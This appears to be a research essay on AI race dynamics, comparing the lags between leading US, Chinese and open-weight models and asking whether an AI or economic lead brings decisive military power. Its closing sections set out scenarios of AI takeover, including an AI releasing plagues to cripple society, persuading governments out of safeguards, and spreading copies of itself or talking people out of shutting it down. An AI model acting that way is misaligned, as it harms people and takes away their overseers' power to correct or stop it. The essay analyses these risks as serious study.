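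The 3.2-fold gap is best read as a result about tests, because progress may have sped up less outside them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's trend with data from real research work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected horizon was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. OpenAI's observed horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected.

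### How far behind the followers are

The leading American companies are at most a few months apart. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, matched OpenAI's GPT-5, released 109 days earlier. In February 2026 the two companies released models on the same day that scored within a point of each other. In April Anthropic's next model roughly matched a Google model released eight weeks earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then 52 days old. These lags are approximate because differences of about a point are well within the margin of error.

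Chinese models are further behind. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and worked out how long ago the best American model had been at that level. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the trends of the best American and Chinese models, using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

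Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. Comparisons of open and closed models therefore largely measure the same gap. Epoch AI repeated its daily calculation for the best open model, and counted it as level with an older closed model unless the closed one was significantly better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day each major open model came out and looked back to the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. The results are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

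| Comparison | Source | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US companies | Scores from Epoch AI | 3.6 months (November 2025) | Under 2 months (October 2026) |
| Chinese behind US models | Epoch AI, then CAISI | 7 months on average (2023 to 2025) | 8 months (April 2026) |
| Open behind closed, general ability | Epoch AI | 3 months on average (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months on average (January to May 2026) |
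| Open behind closed, on release day | Raschka | 130 days (January 2025) | 64 days (November 2026) |
| Open behind closed, hacking | AISI | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |

Estimates of a lead vary by months depending on the tests used. CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as an American model from eight months earlier, while its developer's published results put it only two months behind. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics contest, compared with 100% for OpenAI's best model, but 44% compared with 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of tests, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen, so the private results are probably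 the better guide.

The size of a lead also depends on when it is measured. A follower is closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, then falls a day further behind every day until its next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Release-day figures like Raschka's will therefore usually be lower than averages like Epoch's.

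### Whether the lags have shrunk

The general lag of open models shows no clear trend. Raschka's figures for the lag at release include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026, and the best American open model was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026. The choice of starting point can even reverse the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* dates the widest gap, almost ten months, to DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and finds it has since narrowed to about two to three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to DeepSeek-R1, released one month after V3.

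If the lag in months has stayed about the same while progress has sped up, the gap in capability should have grown. Epoch's three-month average lag corresponded to a 1.35-fold difference in time horizon when horizons doubled every seven months. Its later four-month lag corresponds to a 2.2-fold difference at the current pace. But on Epoch's index, the average gap rose only from 7 points to 8, so how much the gap has widened depends heavily on the scale.

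Hacking offers the best evidence that lags shrink as AI progress speeds up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the older pace, a lag of 6 to 10 months meant a 1.7- to 2.4-fold gap in task length. At the newer pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months means a 1.8- to 2.8-fold gap. The lag fell by about a third, not quite enough to stop the gap from growing (a θ of roughly 0.7). Part of the apparent speedup may be a correction to the earlier estimate, because the newer one covers all progress since late 2024.

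The hacking lag may also have stopped shrinking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October (*Open-weight models*).

The most recent evidence on the size of the gap is less favourable to followers. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the best Chinese model 4 points below the best American one in January 2026 and 18 points below on 8 December. The company changed its tests in between to include more unpublished questions and more long, complex tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. But in just over a month before the December ranking, the top American score rose by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1.

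### What has kept leads short

No company has held first place for long enough to pull away. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and on 8 December it also led Artificial Analysis's ranking. When the lead passes between companies every few weeks, no company can use it to get further ahead. The leading group has been more stable, however. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in the December ranking.

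Rivals also reach the same results at nearly the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both in a blog post that week. The timing suggests that the two companies' systems have similar abilities. The companies may not have found the proofs on the same day, however, since a company with a finished result has a reason to publish when its rival does.

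According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), companies that fall behind can make up for having less computing power by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Inventing is unlikely to favour them, because the richest companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying helps more. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, especially when a follower publishes its model.

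Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, mainly benefits followers. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch's essay estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

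Distillation also has limits that keep a follower behind. Small models learn less from it. On a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 62.1%, and the smallest distilled model scored 33.8%. To reason well across many kinds of task, the follower's own model still seems to need extensive trial and error. The follower also can't start distilling until the stronger model is on sale. If training then takes three months, the leader's time horizon grows 1.8-fold over that period at the current pace. Unless training runs also get shorter, training time will leave followers further behind as progress speeds up.

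### What could lengthen them

Every lag in the table compares models that outsiders can test, but companies do not release everything they have. If a leader used each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while its follower released models immediately, a public lag of three months would be a real lag of six. The leader could also use the unreleased model to speed up its research, and competitors could not distil it. Epoch AI and Raschka warn that private models may make the true gap larger than the public one.

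Secrecy about methods would have a similar effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes it has advances its rivals lack, but outsiders can't tell how many months ahead those advances put it.

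How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. If Kaplan is right, a secret method could be worth more than a large data centre. That advantage could also disappear faster, because a departing employee can take the method to a rival.

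The most visible inequality is in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

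New AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a company with a tenth of the leader's capacity is about 30 months behind in computing if it follows the same growth path. Yet measured lags in capability are mostly under ten months. Copying, distillation and more efficient methods must therefore have made up for much of the difference, so a leader that managed to stop rivals from using them could gain a great deal.

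Unequal computing power could matter more as AI takes over research, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that the gap in capability could then widen even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. The paper predicts that the gap between the United States and China will narrow only slightly in the next two or three years. In the longer run, China might catch up by making more of its own chips, or by smuggling or renting foreign ones.

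### What forecasts assume about leads

AI has started to do a substantial part of AI research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment to mean that AI has roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

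A doubling of research speed would widen the gap only if rivals got it later or not at all. If a leader two months ahead worked twice as fast as its rival for six months, its lead would grow to eight months of work at the rival's pace. If each project doubled its speed when it reached the same level of AI, and neither learned from the other, the leader would still be two months ahead, but that lead would amount to twice as much progress.

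*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo helped write, resembles the second case. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. In July 2027, other American companies release systems close to one OpenBrain had in January, so the lag has lasted even though research has sped up several-fold. China's main project gets closer by stealing one of OpenBrain's models. In October it is about two months behind, but OpenBrain's AI is then making roughly a year of progress every week, so two months would equal more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

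The AI Futures Model, a later forecast from the same group, simulates research at one leading developer instead of a race. It can estimate how fast the leader would improve, but the size of the lead depends on the delay the user assumes for everyone else. Gan's model of an agreement to pause AI development includes a follower, and Gan assumes that discoveries spread to it very quickly. These forecasts disagree about leads because they rest on different assumptions about copying. The measured lags can't show which assumption is right, because they come from a period when people still did most of the copying.

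### From better models to a larger economy

The world economy still grows by only about 3% a year, so nobody has yet observed a race between AI projects in a fast-growing economy. At that rate, a six-month delay leaves a company only about 1.5% smaller, but the same delay between two AI models now means a 3.2-fold difference in time horizon, the length of the tasks they can handle. The model with the longer time horizon doesn't produce 3.2 times as much. It might earn its owner many times more if customers need the longer tasks done, or hardly any more if a weaker model is good enough for most of their work.

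Price affects whether customers choose a follower's model as much as ability does. In spring 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven sets of tests, which gave customers a reason to choose a model that was eight months behind. By December that price advantage had largely gone. According to Huxiu, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42 points in Artificial Analysis's ranking, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. A follower whose model is both worse and more expensive could lose customers much faster than its lag in months would suggest.

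Physical industry would add delays that the AI race so far tells us little about. A follower can collect answers from a rival's model over the internet and train on them, but it can't get a chip factory or a power station that way. Most factories take far longer to build than the leading AI companies take to catch up with one another. If growth came mainly from robots and factories, a project could match the leader's software within months and still be years behind in output.

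## Whether an economic lead gives decisive power, and to whom

A country or company that produced most of the world's output would still have to turn that output into military or political power that its rivals couldn't resist before it could control everyone else. For a single AI system to hold that power, rather than a government or a group of owners, the system's copies would also have to act together.

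### From faster growth to military superiority

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case that fast growth would bring military dominance. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He also thinks robot factories could raise growth to tens of percent a year, enough to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

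Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops or tanks, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

If technology advanced at ten times its old pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage, as in Kokotajlo's argument from older wars. In April 2026, CAISI put Chinese AI eight months behind American AI. With that speedup, an eight-month lead would equal less than seven years of progress at the old pace. For a six-month lead to match the coalition's advantage, technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as before. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if AI improved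 that fast.

The economic part of the argument is weaker. If one country's growth rose from 3% to 30% a year and an equally large rival's did the same two years later, the leader's economy would end up only 1.6 times as large as the rival's. If the leader spent 3% of its output on defence, the rival could match that budget by spending 4.8%.

### Nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have, can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that this breaks the link between economic size and military power. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

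Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the same example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. They put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at 1,000-fold, ten times the gap that Sytsma's model counts as extreme. That advantage has given the two countries little power over North Korea on the issues its government cares about most. But North Korea can also hit Seoul with conventional missiles, so nuclear weapons may not be the only reason it is safe.

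Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can win even if it is smaller. Deterrence therefore works best for what a state values most, such as its territory and its government. A threat of nuclear war over lost export markets or mining rights on asteroids would be less credible. A leading state could respect a nuclear-armed rival's borders and still end up with nearly all the world's output.

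To dominate that rival completely, the leader would need to prevent retaliation. In a summary, Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, lists three ways to do this: destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles.

Each way of preventing nuclear retaliation is very difficult. Radar hardly works under water, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers can hide under netting or among decoys. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation even if Britain has been destroyed. Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to find and hit warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound.

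AI could help with all three, for example by finding faint traces of submarines in data from thousands of sensors. But an attacker can't rehearse the whole operation against real submarines and networks. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each, it succeeds 90% of the time. Without realistic tests, the attacker could not tell whether its chance per launcher was 99% or 99.9%, and if it guessed wrong, it could lose several cities.

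Some strategists think an attacker needs less certainty than this. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20, so a strike that destroyed most of an arsenal could still make American threats more credible. Many academic experts disagree, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States.

### Whether growth would overcome deterrence

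Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence has survived because breaking it costs too much, and that AI could change this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defence could afford to stop every missile. The side ahead in AI could also launch many radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, and use missiles so accurate that small warheads would be enough. Pimpale thinks a strike with these missiles might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to order it.

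The example depends on a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost about as much as the missile. Even a tenfold fall is hard to derive from the accounts of the two rocket companies Pimpale examines. Research and administration make up 49% to 69% of their spending, so if AI did all that work for free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the fall would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which full automation might provide.

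Growth could also make an expensive defence affordable. According to Winter-Levy, a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. That is more than a tenth of America's current annual output, but would be about a hundredth if the economy grew tenfold. Even a well-funded defence could fail, though, because an attacker can build cheap decoys or deliver bombs by other means. Fearon suggests that a state worried about missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

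Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader improves its weapons faster than its rivals adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that work on the first of the American navy's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. An attacker progressing at ten times the old pace would make 110 years' worth of progress in the 11 years the defender took to build one submarine. But defenders can add decoys or make their launchers drive faster in much less time, and they don't need the best AI to do so.

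Faster growth weakens deterrence most when the defender relies on slow construction and fails to see the danger. New satellites and undersea sensors would give the defender some warning, but better software for analysing data the leader already had might give none. Something similar happened on a smaller scale during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was at times slow to make its submarines quieter and the American navy became better at tracking them than most people realise, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

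A leader with the means to strike might also choose not to, as the United States did while it was the only nuclear power.

### Sabotage before the lead matures

Rivals may act before the leader becomes that strong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one state complete control, a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as building normal ones, and rivals could sabotage the construction too.

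Faster growth would make successful sabotage more valuable. An attack that delayed the leader by six months would cancel a six-month lead. That would erase a 41% advantage in output if output doubled every year, but a 64-fold advantage if it doubled every month.

Faster growth would also give rivals a stronger motive to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself at explosive speed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A government that believed this would have little to lose by attacking.

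*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why the fear of disaster might not restrain such a race. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 102. A government can stay safe by waiting, since its own threat of retaliation deters the enemy. In the paper's model of the AI race, the loser can't retaliate, and waiting doesn't reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, so neither side has a reason to hold back. The result assumes that the winner dominates completely, which is exactly what Fearon disputes.

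There are also good reasons to doubt that sabotage would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which a government should attack. The leader's nuclear weapons would also deter an attack. Sabotage would be even harder once the lead depended on factories spread across a continent instead of a few data centres.

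Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House volume, adds that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. That strategy works only if copying remains fast enough. If copying became too slow, a government might not find out until the best moment for sabotage had passed.

### How speed affects coalitions

Countries too weak to resist a leader alone could combine. The table shows how much the leader grows while its rivals spend three months deciding what to do. It also compares the leader with a coalition of ten countries that follow the same growth path six months behind the leader.

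| Doubling time of output | Leader's growth in three months | Coalition's output compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.7% | 9.9 times as large |
| 1 year | 19% | 7.1 times as large |
| 4 months | 68% | 3.5 times as large |
| 1 month | 700% | About a sixth as large |

At the better-supported growth rates, a coalition delayed by a few months could still be much larger than the leader. With monthly doubling, even ten followers together would be too small. Faster growth therefore weakens coalitions more consistently than it weakens sabotage, because a coalition's strength depends on its members' combined size, while a saboteur needs only one successful attack.

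A coalition that controls supplies could have more power than its size suggests. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, proposes that countries agree on safety standards for AI and cut off advanced chips to anyone who breaks them. If that failed, they could impose embargoes or threaten military action. Cutting off chips would not work against a leader that could make its own.

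Such a coalition would have to form early. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years of negotiation and research into how to check compliance. Pimpale argues that once one country is far ahead, it has no reason to sign a treaty that benefits only those behind it. Even in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put nuclear technology under international control. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group attributed this to Soviet fears of being outvoted at the United Nations.

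### Decisive power without a larger economy

An attacker may not need to be larger or more advanced overall. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage if it were better at one form of attack than everyone else was at defending against it. In Sotala's example, an AI that is good at biological warfare and moderately good at running factories could release plagues that cripple human society, then use drone factories it had bought legally to take over abandoned facilities.

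Gaining decisive power would not require a fast takeoff. A small edge could be enough where attack is easier than defence, because defenders have to stop every attack. Sotala thinks ordinary economic growth has often given attackers a temporary advantage of this kind.

The attacker also has to survive its own attack. An AI that relied on power stations run by people would lose its electricity if it destroyed their society, so it would have reason not to attack unless it expected people to shut it down anyway. A reader of Sotala's post pointed out that this protection weakens as more of the economy is automated. Growth could therefore matter even in Sotala's scenario, because it would provide the machines that let an AI do without people, though how fast the economy grew after that would make little difference.

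Kokotajlo has argued that people could lose control of the future before world output accelerates at all, because new technology takes time to spread through the economy and an AI might need less time than that to overcome its opponents. In one of his scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to talk a government out of effective safeguards.

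Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as his historical precedent. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although world output was still growing about as slowly as it had for centuries. This shows that conquest can come before fast growth, but not that one state can conquer everyone, since several competing empires held these territories between them.

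The Spanish conquests in Mexico and Peru come closest to a takeover by a small group. Members of KatjaGrace's reading group debated whether a few hundred men had held a decisive advantage, since European diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a world war and being in charge when it ended.

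Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, according to Kokotajlo. Developers could turn AI into useful products much faster than they did with earlier technologies, so each system could speed up the economy before a much better one appeared. If Kokotajlo is right instead, the growth rate after advanced AI matters much less to who wins, because the contest would be over before fast growth could widen anyone's lead. A small advantage in hacking, persuasion or weapons could then matter more than a large advantage in economic output.

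### From one project to one system

Even if a project gained decisive power, copies of its AI might serve owners with different goals. Leading companies also release new models every few months, and a new model might not share the goals of the one it replaced.

The project's home government could also use its police and courts to take control of the company. Fast growth would give officials less time to act but make the company's power easier to notice. After a takeover, copies of the AI might serve separate ministries, courts and armed forces, whose leaders could still check one another's power.

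Those checks could disappear if every copy obeyed the same person. Fearon cites a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that a company's leaders, a head of state or military officers could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Aschenbrenner argues that a robotic army and police force would protect a dictator from the coups and rebellions that ended earlier dictatorships. Even if one AI system then ran the country, the dictator would hold power for as long as the system obeyed.

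The AI system itself could take power if it stopped obeying. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent AI could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people not to switch it off. They think a race makes this more likely because competitors cut back on safety.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence with a decisive advantage to be more likely to form a singleton than a human group with the same advantage, partly because people are cautious. As a member of Katja Grace's reading group put it, the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI that cared only about the average result might accept it.

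For one AI system to hold decisive power, its project would have to get ahead of every rival, including states with nuclear weapons. No customer, competitor or government could be left in control of enough copies of the system, or enough other AI, to resist it. The copies and their successors would have to keep pursuing the same goals even when different users gave them conflicting orders. People would also have to lose the ability to correct the system or shut it down, because otherwise whoever could do so would hold the power.

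Faster growth makes the loss of human control more likely, since a company or army that waited for people to approve each decision would fall behind. But it does not make the AI copies more likely to share a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how society could gradually hand decisions to automated systems until it could no longer manage without them. People could lose control in this way to many systems with different owners and goals, none of which had a decisive advantage over the others.
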